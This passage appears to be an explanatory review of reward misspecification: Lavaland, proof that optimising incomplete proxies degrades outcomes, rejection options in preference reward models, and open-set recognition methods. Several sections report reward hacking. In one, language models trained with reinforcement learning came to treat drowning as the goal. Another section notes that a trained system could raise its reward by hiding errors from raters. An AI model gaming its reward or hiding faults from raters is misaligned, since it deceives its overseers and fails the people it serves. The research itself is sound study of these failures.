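The method reduced the robot's encounters with lava in both simple versions and worked about as well with the 50 raw readings. Lava produces its own pattern of readings, and a reward that penalises this pattern fits Alice's choice as well as her actual reward does. The robot could therefore avoid lava without a label for it.

The robot did worse when Alice's reward depended on the classifier. It could still use the raw readings to infer her wishes, but it had to explain behaviour that came from the classifier's labels. It needed to find a linear reward that roughly matched this behaviour while working out which parts of that reward were uncertain.

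A robot that received only the labels would do even worse. Lava labelled "target" would have the same features as a real target, and the training map gives good evidence that Alice likes targets. Even the worst sampled weight for "target" would probably be high, so the cautious planner would drive into the lava just as the literal one does. Worst-case planning can protect against an unnamed outcome only if the features the planner receives distinguish it from the named ones.

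The researchers also point out that the robot avoids good novelties as well as bad ones. If Alice never thought of a giant pot of gold, some plausible rewards penalise it, so the robot stays away. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key to dealing with this.

The method needs a candidate reward close to the true one. It also has to solve a planning problem repeatedly during inference, which is easy on a small grid but takes a lot of computation in a complex environment. Its model of Alice's mistakes is simple and doesn't allow for systematic bias.

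Anca Dragan, who co-wrote the Lavaland paper, returned to it in a 2024 talk, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*. Dragan used to worry that a robot told to clean a room would lack the information that people value a house of cards standing in it. Today's language models contain this information, but Dragan now worries that developers have no reliable way to turn it into the goal that a system optimises, and instead train a reward model on human feedback. That model's training data may not include some bad feature that lies on the best route to its goal, just as Alice's training map had no lava.

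Dragan argues that it would help to keep a full range of possible rewards instead of settling on a single estimate, as current training does. A system could then learn that a little persuasion was good in training without inferring that a lot would be better. This wouldn't correct feedback that is systematically wrong.

### Rewards that leave something out

In the simplest version of Lavaland, the robot can detect lava and nothing is mislabelled, but the reward leaves lava out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied such omissions in general and proved that, under certain conditions, optimising the incomplete reward eventually makes outcomes arbitrarily bad.

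Their model describes the world by $L$ attributes that a person cares about. Increasing any attribute raises both the person's utility $U$ and a cost $C$. The cost cannot exceed zero, which represents limited resources. A robot receives a proxy utility that depends on only $J$ of the attributes, with $J < L$, and gradually changes the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

One of their examples is a content recommendation system. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being, and the squares of these four values can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only the first two, which are easier to measure. The table shows one possible course of optimisation, using made-up starting values and assuming that no attribute can fall below zero.

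| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

True utility rises at first, because the system uses spare resources and makes worthwhile trades. True utility then falls below its starting value while the proxy keeps rising.

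The loss here is small because the neglected attributes stop at zero. The theorem applies to worlds where lowering an attribute frees resources however low it already is. It requires that, for every utility level $u$, the set of possible states with utility of at least $u$ is compact. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. If this holds, and some omitted attribute can fall low enough, fully optimising any continuous proxy that rises with each attribute it includes must push true utility below $u$.

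The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy score among all those with utility of at least $u$. The robot can raise that score by slightly lowering an omitted attribute and using the freed resources to increase one that the proxy includes. The highest proxy scores must therefore belong to states with utility below $u$, whichever optimisation algorithm the robot uses.

This result depends on strong assumptions that the proxy never changes, the robot optimises it to the limit, and everything competes for the same resources. If the robot could leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged, optimising a well-chosen proxy would be safe because the proxy would match true utility. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. Their other remedy is for people to keep revising the goal, which raises the question of how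 to add new features to it.

### Omission and mislabelling do different damage

If a reward omits lava, the robot crosses it only when this saves time. If a classifier labels lava as a target, the robot is rewarded for reaching it, so it may seek lava out even on a map with plenty of safe routes. Mislabelling can therefore cause harm without competition for resources, and the harm can come on the first trip, without the early gains shown in the table.

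The repairs differ too. Alice can fix an omission by adding a penalty for lava to her reward, provided that the robot can detect lava, but the penalty does nothing if the classifier never outputs "lava". Having the robot preserve everything left out of the reward isn't enough either, because the robot earns reward by driving to a cell labelled "target".

A wrong value for one state can make a planner do very badly, even when the error looks small. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, a 2025 theoretical paper, gives an example with a common state worth 0, an intermediate state worth −1 and a final goal worth a large amount $M$. After reaching the goal, the agent has to spend a very long time in the common state. If $M$ is 100 and the wait lasts 1,000 steps, for instance, pursuing the goal earns only about 0.1 per step. Suppose the proxy reward covers all three states but is wrong about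 only the intermediate one, which it values at 5, a twentieth of the goal's value. The agent maximises the proxy by staying in the intermediate state forever, for a true reward of −1 per step.

### How much would a safe reward have to specify?

It may seem that designers could avoid both problems by describing outcomes in more detail. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information this would take. They consider a very capable agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed reward based only on outcomes. For its true performance to reach a safety threshold $V^\dagger$, the written reward must contain at least this much information about the true one:

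$$\frac{1}{p}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\epsilon)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which the agent could bring about any particular outcome, and $\epsilon$ reflects how well the agent would do if it optimised an arbitrary reward. The second factor, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the probabilities $V^\dagger$ and $\epsilon$ are. The reward has to identify roughly $1/p$ safe outcomes, because any single one may be unattainable.

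For example, with $V^\dagger = 0.5$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $p$ equal to one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits. A person's choice between two responses provides at most one bit, so designers would need at least that many choices, which a large company could collect. Marklund and colleagues get prohibitive figures by supposing that specifying a single safe outcome could take terabytes, which makes $\epsilon$ extremely small. Much of the disagreement about this result is therefore likely to be about how rare safe outcomes are.

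The other doubtful assumption is that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. The researchers relax it by grouping outcomes into known cells. The reward is the same throughout each cell, and rewards in different cells are unrelated. This is like giving a designer a perfect set of categories. The bound still applies, but $p$ now measures how attainable a whole cell is. Real values probably have more structure, since someone who dislikes fire is likely to dislike lava too.

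Their theory also suggests that weaker optimisation can limit the damage. Under their conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe because it takes skill to reach the worst outcomes. They prove that an agent can still improve on uninformed behaviour by optimising an imperfect reward only weakly. Developers already do something like this when they stop training early or penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point. However, a weaker optimiser also misses some of the good outcomes.

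### Tests of learned rewards on unfamiliar outcomes

An experiment in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) closely resembles Lavaland. Language models were given small grid worlds as text, without an explanation of the symbols or the goal. They correctly took the letter L to mean lava, but GPT-5-mini still scored about −34 on a test with lava, where the maximum is roughly 40. In one failed run, it recognised the lava and planned to go through a gap, but misjudged its own position and walked into the lava.

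The researchers then trained smaller models with reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more frequent when it earns more reward. This largely solved the lava test, but in a world where the model had to cross an island without falling into the water, models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters came to treat water as the goal. Reaching either one ends the episode, and each step loses a point, so a model that drowned after five steps lost fewer points than one that wandered for 50. Training therefore reinforced the models' misreading of the map, even though the reward was correct in this case. One run of a 14-billion-parameter model reached the real goal reliably, but other runs did not.

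Learned reward models also have trouble when people's preferences change. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether 24 reward models could pick which of four responses to a prompt, each in a different style, suited a particular user's preference. The best model did so 49.27% of the time. The responses were all ordinary text, so this result is stronger evidence about unfamiliar preferences than about unfamiliar outcomes.

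Robots provide a more direct test, because a task can go wrong in ways that nobody recorded. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models that watch a video of a robot and score its progress from 1 to 5. None did well across all tasks. Part of the difficulty is that most robot videos show successes, so the researchers created failures by pairing successful videos with the wrong instruction or cutting them off before the end. Training on these examples helped. Their own 8-billion-parameter model outperformed much larger ones and gave better results when they used it to train a real robot.

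These artificial failures cover wrong tasks and unfinished ones. Neither method can produce a video in which the robot puts the cup on the shelf and breaks a vase on the way. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a model that judges success can reject only the kinds of failure its negative examples cover, unless it can check the result against the instruction.

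A test of 27 reward models on 1,117 videos of real robots found that the best models' final scores were good enough to choose between complete attempts or filter out bad ones. Scores given during an attempt were less reliable and tended to rise as the attempt went on, even when the task itself had not progressed. No model output a warning when the camera view needed to judge the attempt was missing.

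Liang and colleagues conclude that the accuracy a reward model needs depends on how hard another system optimises the model's score. A model accurate enough to sort finished videos may not be accurate enough to train a robot. They cite an experiment called CriticHack, in which optimising a robot's behaviour against a fixed learned reward made the robot complete the task more often but also handle the wrong object more often.

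## Can a reward model trained on comparisons say that no option is acceptable?

A reward model trained only on which of two responses people prefer can't show whether either one is acceptable. Its scores rank the responses to a prompt, but no score marks the threshold for acceptability. Developers can add that threshold by letting raters reject every response and then training on the rejections. Some recent datasets include rejections, but developers often discard them before training.

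### Why comparisons fix no zero point

Most of these reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and is also used to rank sports teams. If the two responses to a prompt $x$ have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, a rater prefers the first with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, describe what the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Each response has one true score, and each rater adds a personal bias to it. When a rater compares two responses, the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, which is similar in shape to a normal distribution. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

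The formula is a softmax over two responses, so adding the same number to both scores doesn't change the predicted probability, as with a classifier's logits. With scores of 2 and 1, the predicted probability that raters prefer the first response is 0.73, and it is the same with scores of −1 and −2. The first pair could be two good answers and the second two dangerous ones, but no number of comparisons within each pair would reveal this.

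The unknown constant can also differ between prompts, because raters normally compare responses to the same prompt. *HelpSteer2* (2024) warns that a response scoring 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than one scoring 2 on another. Comparisons across prompts, which Sun and colleagues favour, would link the scores but still leave one constant undetermined.

A trained model outputs definite numbers, but the position of zero depends on arbitrary factors such as the model's starting weights. As *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) points out, this makes it difficult to set a reliable acceptance threshold. The best of several responses may still be bad, even though Sun and colleagues are right that a system needs only the correct order to pick it.

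Letting people mark a tie doesn't let them tell the reward model that both options are unacceptable. A tie option is still useful, because leaving it out can distort the learned gaps between scores, according to *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024). But *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) derives the probability of a tie under two standard models, and in both it depends only on the difference between the scores. Two excellent answers are therefore as likely to tie as two terrible ones with the same score difference. Some researchers still don't let people declare a tie or reject both options. In *PAWS* (2026), ten people compared pairs of robot videos and had to pick a winner every time.

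### Adding an outside option

An outside option is a choice, offered beside the candidates, that rejects all of them. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, take the idea from economic models of choice. They assume that a rater's utility for option $i$ is a fixed score $\tilde{R}_i$ plus random noise from a Gumbel distribution, and that the rater picks the option with the highest total. Option 0 is rejection, and options 1 to $J$ are the responses. This kind of noise leads to a softmax over all the options:

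$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(\tilde{R}_i)}{\sum_{j=0}^{J} \exp(\tilde{R}_j)}$$

Only differences between scores matter here too, so we can subtract $\tilde{R}_0$ from every score. Writing $R_i = \tilde{R}_i - \tilde{R}_0$ gives rejection a score of exactly zero, and since $e^0 = 1$,

$$P(\text{choose } i) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{1 + \sum_{j=1}^{J} e^{R_j}}, \qquad P(\text{reject all}) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j=1}^{J} e^{R_j}}$$

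The two pairs of scores that Bradley-Terry could not separate now predict very different behaviour:

| Scores | Choose first | Choose second | Reject both | First preferred, if the rater rejects neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| −1 and −2 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

Adding a constant to every score would change the predicted rate at which raters reject both responses, so the data now determine the constant. A response's score is the logarithm of the ratio of how often raters choose it to how often they reject both, so a positive score means they choose it more often than they reject both.

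The dividing line can still vary by prompt. Rho and Lee expect raters to be stricter about a factual question than a creative one, so a poem and a medical answer that both score 1 may not be equally good.

The formula also probably underestimates how often raters would reject a large set of similar bad responses. It predicts that they would reject a single response with a score of −2 about 88% of the time, but a set of 20 such responses only 27% of the time. This is because the formula gives each response its own random noise, which will probably make at least one of the 20 seem acceptable. Rho and Lee acknowledge that closely related options need a more complicated model. In practice, they compare the best response's score with a threshold instead of using the predicted chance of rejection.

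Developers also have to keep rejections in their natural proportion. Suppose raters reject both responses 10% of the time and choose each one 45% of the time. If developers resample the data to make the three outcomes equally common, every learned score falls by about 1.5, and many acceptable responses fall below zero. Removing rejections raises the scores, which grow without limit as the share of rejections approaches zero. With no rejections left, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

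### False acceptances in best-of-N sampling

A common way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which a system generates $N$ responses and returns the one with the highest score. Rho and Lee count a false acceptance when the winner's learned score is above zero but its true score is below. False acceptances are most likely on hard prompts, where almost every response is bad. As with the planner that searches a whole map for a "target" cell, more candidates mean more chances of an error. If all the responses are bad and each independently has a 5% chance of a learned score above zero, the chance that at least one of 32 gets such a score is 81%.

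Rho and Lee tested this with Gemma 3 270M, a very small language model that they trained to write positive film reviews. The model wrote two continuations of each negative review's opening, and a separate sentiment classifier gave each continuation a true score between −1 and 1. To simulate a rater, the researchers added random noise to the two scores and to the outside option's score of zero, then recorded the option with the highest result as the rater's choice. They trained the reward model on 10,000 of these simulated choices.

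As the number of samples per prompt increased from 1 to 32, the winners' average true score rose, but so did false acceptances, from 104 to 210. The reward model's zero point wasn't enough to prevent this because the system was choosing the highest of 32 imperfect scores, which made zero too low a threshold for the winner.

The researchers therefore raised the threshold as the number of samples grew. They generated 150 responses to each of 500 prompts, and used the learned scores to find prompts where fewer than 5% of responses were likely to be acceptable. Let $F(r)$ be the share of responses to these hard prompts that score $r$ or less. The threshold for $N$ samples, $\tau_N$, then solves

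$$F(\tau_N)^N = F(0)$$

This makes the best of $N$ responses to a hard prompt as likely to fail as a single response with a threshold of zero. The thresholds were about 0.60 for 16 samples and 0.75 for 32. The system generated 16 responses and stopped if the best one passed 0.60. Otherwise, it generated 16 more and applied the higher threshold to all 32. False acceptances fell from 210 to 63.

Rho and Lee emphasise that average quality hardly changed, but the system also became much more likely to turn down good responses. The number of acceptable winners it rejected rose from 74 to 548. It rejected 884 of 2,000 winners in total, and 62% of those were acceptable. (The paper says that it used 1,000 test prompts, but its counts add up to 2,000.)

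The test is too small and artificial to predict how well the method would work for a chatbot. The simulated raters followed exactly the formula that the reward model assumes, and they applied the same standard to every prompt. Their choices were also very noisy, since even a response with a perfect score of 1, offered alone, would lose to the outside option 27% of the time. The most important limitation for unnamed outcomes is that the raters judged responses only on sentiment, so a glowing review with a hidden message would have counted as acceptable.

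### What developers do with rejections

Some large datasets have let human raters reject both responses. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five people judge each pair of responses. Six of the seven options ranged from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". The seventh, "Neither response is valid", was for pairs so bad that picking a winner would be pointless. The researchers left out an "equally good" option to encourage raters to look harder for small differences. They coded "neither" judgements as −100 and excluded them before training, so the reward model never learned from them.

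The successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), has more than 40,000 pairs and is even stricter, excluding any pair if even one rater judged that neither response was valid. This gives cleaner comparisons but also discards cases in which one careful rater noticed a serious fault that the others missed.

Some evidence suggests that pairs of bad answers make poor training material. *AIR* (2025) reports that a language model trained on pairs with a high-scoring winner scored 9.35 points higher overall than one trained on pairs with a low-scoring winner. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) found a much weaker effect, and one of its two models did slightly better when trained on low-quality pairs. Both papers measured the quality of the trained model's answers, not whether a reward model can recognise unacceptable ones.

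Absolute ratings are another way to get a zero point. The raters for HelpSteer2 also scored each response separately, from 0 to 4, for qualities such as helpfulness. Developers can use a reward model trained to predict these scores to compare responses across prompts, and could decide that anything below 2 is unacceptable. Ratings are coarser than comparisons, though. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so it makes sense to collect both kinds of judgement.

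*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* trains a reward model to predict a probability for each possible rating. Some of its training pairs also have labels of "good", "normal" or "bad", which tie the ratings to absolute quality. Adding these labels changed average accuracy on four benchmarks by between −0.3 and +0.7 points. But benchmarks that mostly test ranking can't show much of the benefit of a zero point. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), for example, every item outside a special subset for ties has exactly one correct response out of four, so a model could get a perfect score on those items without ever having to reject all four.

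Developers can also make abstention one of the candidates. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) does this for legal questions paired with a retrieved document. If the document doesn't contain the answer, a response that declines to answer is ranked above any attempt. This works even with Bradley-Terry, because the unknown constant cancels when an answer and an abstention are scored on the same prompt and compared. However, the model learns about only one kind of failure, which the designers already knew to look for. The researchers also discard ties, including every comparison between two attempts at an unanswerable question.

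### "Both are bad" votes

The largest public collection of rejections comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. Voters can choose either answer, a tie, or "both are bad". In the public log from May 2023 to August 2024, 17.0% of about 1.8 million votes were "both are bad" and 18.7% were ordinary ties.

Analysts often treat "both are bad" votes as ordinary ties or drop them. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) excludes these votes and then sets the average score to zero, since its predictions depend only on differences between scores. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat all draws alike. They found that draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts, and suggest that both models tend to succeed on these. That may be true of ordinary ties, but voters choose "both are bad" when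 they think both models failed.

Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, do use these votes. They trained language models on up to 1.5 million Arena votes to read a prompt and predict a score for each of 130 chatbots on it. To handle rejections, they imagine an additional "bad" chatbot whose score is always zero. If the two real chatbots have scores $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$, the probabilities are

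$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{e^{\beta_A}}{e^{\beta_A} + \lambda e^{\beta_B} + 1}, \qquad P(\text{both bad}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta_A} + e^{\beta_B}}$$

where a larger $\lambda$ makes ordinary ties more likely. When $\lambda = 1$ there are no ties, and this is exactly the outside-option formula. The scores therefore carry information about absolute quality, and on a hard prompt the model could predict that every chatbot will probably fail. It makes this prediction before any chatbot has answered, though, so it can't judge a particular response.

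Real votes also show that the zero point moves. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes between chatbots that hadn't changed. For the same pair of chatbots, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all 14 pairs with enough votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. In 2024, however, the stronger chatbot's share of the votes that picked a winner didn't change.

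If we ignore ties and assume that both chatbots in a pair are equally good, the outside-option formula implies that the rise in the rejection rate from 15.5% to 23.3% corresponds to a drop in scores from about 1.0 to about 0.5. A reward model trained on the earlier votes would therefore accept some responses that later voters would reject.

The change wasn't just due to new voters, because the same voters also became harsher over time. Harder prompts didn't explain it either, as far as the researchers could measure. They could not tell whether people had raised their standards or were noticing more flaws. Someone who wants a model to keep up with users' expectations may welcome the shift, but it is a problem for a fixed safety threshold. The researchers corrected for it using the change in votes on other unchanged chatbots over the same months, which cut the average trend from 1.40 points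 a month to 0.19. They recommend asking raters separately which response is better and whether each is acceptable.

### Training can remove the zero point again

Even if a reward model has a sound zero point, the system it trains may not learn it. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the system generates several responses to a prompt, and training makes each one more or less likely depending on whether its reward is above or below the group's average. If four responses have rewards of −1, −2, −3 and −4, the average is −2.5, so training reinforces the first two even though all four are unacceptable. *RLP* (2025), which uses this method to train a model's reasoning, defends such updates on the grounds that the reinforced option is "less harmful than its peers". This is reasonable only if the system must choose one of the four rather than decline.

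*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes the same difficulty in an experiment on trivia questions. Raising the threshold for answering lowers every answer's reward by the same amount. If all the sampled responses are answers, subtracting the average reward cancels that change, so the threshold affects training only when at least one sample is an abstention. Suppose the fourth response above had declined to answer and received a reward of 0. The average would be −1.5, and abstaining would get the strongest reinforcement. But a model that never abstains won't produce such a sample, so developers may first have to teach it to abstain in some other way.

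### Harms that raters don't notice

An outside option records only that a rater rejected a response. If raters don't notice a harm, they have no reason to reject the response that contains it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, warns that raters may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong.

A few observant raters may not be enough to fix this. Suppose one rater in ten notices a dangerous error in a response and always rejects it, while the other nine judge the response as if its score were 2. If the only alternative is rejection, about 79% of raters accept the response, so its learned score is about 1.3, well above zero. A system trained on these scores could also raise its reward from 1.3 to 2 by hiding the error from every rater.

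A rejection doesn't record what was wrong either. If Alice's raters reject one video because the robot drove into lava and another because it went in circles, both videos get the same label. The reward model has to learn from other examples what the rejected videos have in common, and Alice doesn't find out that her list needs a category for lava. Written reasons would help her. The HelpSteer raters had to justify each choice in a sentence or two, but developers who remove the rejected pairs lose those explanations too.

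Raters also can't reject what they don't see. If lava never appears in Alice's videos, the reward model could score crusted lava as highly as a dirt path, even if the raters had an outside option for every video.

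## Does an explicit "none of the above" class solve the problem?

Alice could give her robot's classifier a fourth label, "unknown", for ground that isn't dirt, grass or target. A none-of-the-above class can catch many outcomes that look very different from the listed ones, but far fewer that look similar. The main difficulty is teaching the classifier when to use the label, because Alice can't collect examples of everything she hasn't thought of. She must also decide what the robot does when the classifier outputs "unknown", since having an "other" class didn't prevent a self-driving car's fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona.

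### Open-set recognition

In computer vision, open-set recognition is the task of sorting inputs into known categories while rejecting everything else. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013) first formally defined the task in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, where they wrote that "labeling something new, novel, or unknown should always be a valid outcome".

Scheirer and colleagues start from the observation that ordinary classifiers divide up the whole space of possible inputs. A classifier that separates dogs from birds and frogs may draw a flat boundary between them. It then labels everything on one side a dog, including a raccoon that falls there, however little the input resembles the dogs in the training data. Their method adds a second boundary on the other side of the dogs, so that only inputs in the slab between the two boundaries are labeled "dog".

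They call the region far from all known examples open space. Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, give formulas for it and the associated risk. If $A_y$ is the set of inputs that a classifier $f$ labels $y$, the formulas amount to

$$\mathcal{O} = S_o \setminus \bigcup_{i} B_r(x_i), \qquad R_{\mathcal{O}}(f) = \frac{\text{volume of } A_y \cap \mathcal{O}}{\text{volume of } A_y \cap S_o}$$

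Here $B_r(x_i)$ is a ball of radius $r$ around the training example $x_i$, and $S_o$ is a much larger ball that contains all the training examples and the open space around them. The open space risk $R_{\mathcal{O}}$ is therefore the share of the region assigned to a label that lies far from every training example.

Suppose the robot has only a heat sensor that reads from 0 to 1,000 degrees. Alice's examples of dirt cover every temperature from 5 to 35 degrees, and $r$ is 5, so open space begins at 40. A classifier that labels every reading as dirt has an open space risk of 960/1,000, or 0.96. If it labels only readings up to 50 degrees as dirt, the risk falls to 10/50, or 0.2. With a limit of 40 degrees, the risk is zero, but the robot no longer recognises a dirt path that the sun has heated to 42 degrees.

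Scheirer and colleagues therefore define open-set recognition as minimising $R_{\mathcal{O}}(f) + \lambda R_{\mathcal{E}}(f)$, where $R_{\mathcal{E}}$ measures errors on the training data and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Their open space risk, $R_{\mathcal{O}}$, measures only volume, not how often the robot will meet a given kind of ground or how much harm it would do there. They point out that including such factors would require assumptions about the unknown classes.

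### A fixed score for "unknown"

The easiest way to add the class is to give "unknown" a fixed logit of 0, as Rho and Lee do for rejection. Take a patch of ground with logits of −2 for dirt, −6 for grass and −6 for target. Ordinary softmax gives dirt a probability of 0.965. With the extra class,

$$P(\text{unknown}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2} + e^{-6} + e^{-6}} \approx 0.88$$

The robot now rejects a patch that resembles none of its categories. But if crusted lava produces logits of (4, 0, 0), "unknown" gets a probability of only 0.02 and dirt gets 0.95. The fixed logit helps only when a novel input produces low logits for every category.

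A "none of the above" class with a logit of 0 wins outright only when every other logit is negative, which rarely happens in many networks. If the other logits sum to zero, as they roughly did in Dietterich and Guyer's networks, the largest can't be negative, so the extra class can never win outright.

Training with the extra class included doesn't fix this unless some examples are labeled "unknown". On a picture of dirt, the classifier can reduce its loss by raising all three ordinary logits together, since this takes probability away from "unknown". Without examples labeled "unknown", the loss doesn't penalize the classifier for also giving lava high ordinary logits.

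### Collecting and inventing examples

Alice could collect pictures of snow, carpet, gravel and anything else she can find, and label them all "unknown". *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) tested such a class, using 300,000 random images as the outliers. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, the extra class cut the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted, averaged over six test sets, from 51.1% to 5.7% for CIFAR-10 and from 77.2% to 27.5% for CIFAR-100.

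These are large improvements, but they depend on how well the outliers represent what the system will encounter. Two of the six test sets for each classifier were noise, which is easier to anticipate than lava. In a paper on deep networks discussed below, Bendale and Boult say that an "other" class can cover known unknowns, the uninteresting things designers have examples of, but that nobody can train on every possible unknown object. *Learning and the Unknown* (2019), a survey of the field, also calls a background class insufficient, because a classifier may not be uncertain about an unknown input.

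Training on outliers can also make the class too broad. Rashid and colleagues cite a warning from earlier research that damaged pictures of familiar things may resemble the outliers. The model might then label a dirt path under an orange street lamp "unknown".

Developers can invent examples instead, and some methods do this by training a generative network to produce images of imaginary categories. *Learning Placeholders for Open-Set Recognition* (Zhou, Ye and Zhan, 2021) describes a method called PROSER that needs less computation. It adds a placeholder class to a trained classifier and then continues the training.

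PROSER trains the classifier on half of each batch of images to rank the correct category first and the placeholder second. A picture of dirt should score highest for dirt, next for the placeholder, and lower for grass and target. This is meant to make the placeholder come first when a picture shows none of the three, because no category should stand out. For the other half, PROSER blends the internal features of two images from different categories, such as dirt and grass, and trains the classifier to assign the blend to the placeholder. Finally, it adjusts the placeholder's logit so that the classifier recognises 95% of held-out images from the known categories as known.

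In a test with six known CIFAR-10 categories and four novel ones, PROSER reached an AUROC of 0.891, compared with 0.677 for the highest softmax probability. It barely reduced accuracy on known categories, from 92.8% to 92.6% in a separate comparison. On Tiny-ImageNet, with 20 known categories and 180 novel ones, its AUROC was only 0.693, where guessing would score 0.5, but this was still better than softmax at 0.577 and a generative method at 0.580.

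Blends fill the gaps between known categories, which should tighten the region for each category. But they contain only features of dirt, grass and targets. If lava has a feature that none of these have, no blend will contain it. And if lava has the same features as dirt, it will lie among the dirt examples, not in a gap.

### OpenMax

OpenMax adds an "unknown" class without needing examples of unknown things to train it. Bendale and Boult (2015) introduced it in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*. It compares all of an input's logits with those that the predicted category normally produces:

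1. For each category, average the logits of the training examples that the network classified correctly.
2. Measure how far each of these examples lies from the average, and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the largest distances. The main experiment used the 20 largest.
3. For a new input, take the $\alpha$ categories with the highest logits. For the category ranked $i$, use its fitted distribution to calculate $W_i$, the probability that the input is too far from the average to belong to it.
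4. Multiply that category's logit by $\omega_i = 1 - \frac{\alpha - i}{\alpha} W_i$. The total amount removed from all the logits becomes the logit for "unknown".
5. Apply softmax to the revised logits, including the new one. Reject the input if "unknown" wins or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

(The formula printed in the paper has $1 - W_i$ in place of $W_i$, which would penalise typical inputs, but the text describes the version given here.)

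Suppose that real dirt looks a little like grass to Alice's classifier and typically gives logits of (8, 4, −2). Lava gives (4, 0, 0), which is far from this pattern, so $W_1$ is 0.9. With $\alpha = 3$, the weight for dirt is $1 - \frac{2}{3} \times 0.9 = 0.4$. The logit for dirt drops to 1.6 and "unknown" gets the other 2.4. The other two logits are zero, so they add nothing to "unknown". "Unknown" has a probability of 0.61 and dirt 0.28, so the robot rejects a patch that it would have accepted with the fixed logit.

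If dirt usually gives exactly (4, 0, 0), however, $W_1$ is close to zero and OpenMax removes almost nothing. "Unknown" then has a logit of about 0 and a probability of 0.02, just as in the simplest version.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an early image network, with 50,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs, 15,000 from categories the network had never seen, and 15,000 "fooling" images. These are computer-made patterns that people can't recognise but networks label with near certainty. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than softmax with the best threshold did, and 9,847 more than the unmodified network. It was especially good at rejecting fooling images, which had a high logit for one category but lacked the usual pattern across the others.

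The researchers also prove that OpenMax limits open space risk, but they measure distance between sets of logits, so lava that gives the same logits as dirt isn't in open space. They acknowledge that the system probably won't reject an unknown class that is only a fine-grained variant of a known one, such as a different type of shark.

### A class that wins far from the data

Collected outliers and ordinary logits leave a gap far from the training data, where a ReLU network can become almost certain of one category. Rashid and colleagues close this gap by giving the extra class a logit that grows faster than the others. Let $G(x)$ be the list of features that the network computes just before its logits. An ordinary logit is a weighted sum of these features, while the logit for the extra class, number $k+1$, uses their squares:

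$$z_{k+1}(x) = w_{k+1} \cdot G(x)^2 + b_{k+1}$$

Every weight in $w_{k+1}$ must be positive. Rashid and colleagues prove that, under this constraint, no listed category's probability can approach 1 as the scale of an input grows. For ReLU networks in which no two features respond identically within any linear region, they prove the stronger result that, for almost every input $x$, the extra class eventually becomes the most likely label as $x$ is multiplied by larger and larger numbers.

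With a single feature $g$, the proof reduces to comparing a straight line with a parabola. Suppose the logit for dirt is $2g$ and the logit for "unknown" is $0.1g^2 - 3$. At $g = 10$, dirt has the higher logit, 20 to 7. The two are equal at about $g = 21$, and at $g = 50$ "unknown" is higher, 247 to 100. If crusted lava gives $g = 3$, the same as a normal dirt path, dirt has the higher logit for both, 6 to −2.1.

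The theorem describes only behaviour in the limit and sets no distance at which the prediction must become "unknown", so it doesn't cover novelties close to known classes. It also doesn't apply to a network that normalises its final features, because normalisation bounds both the features and their squares.

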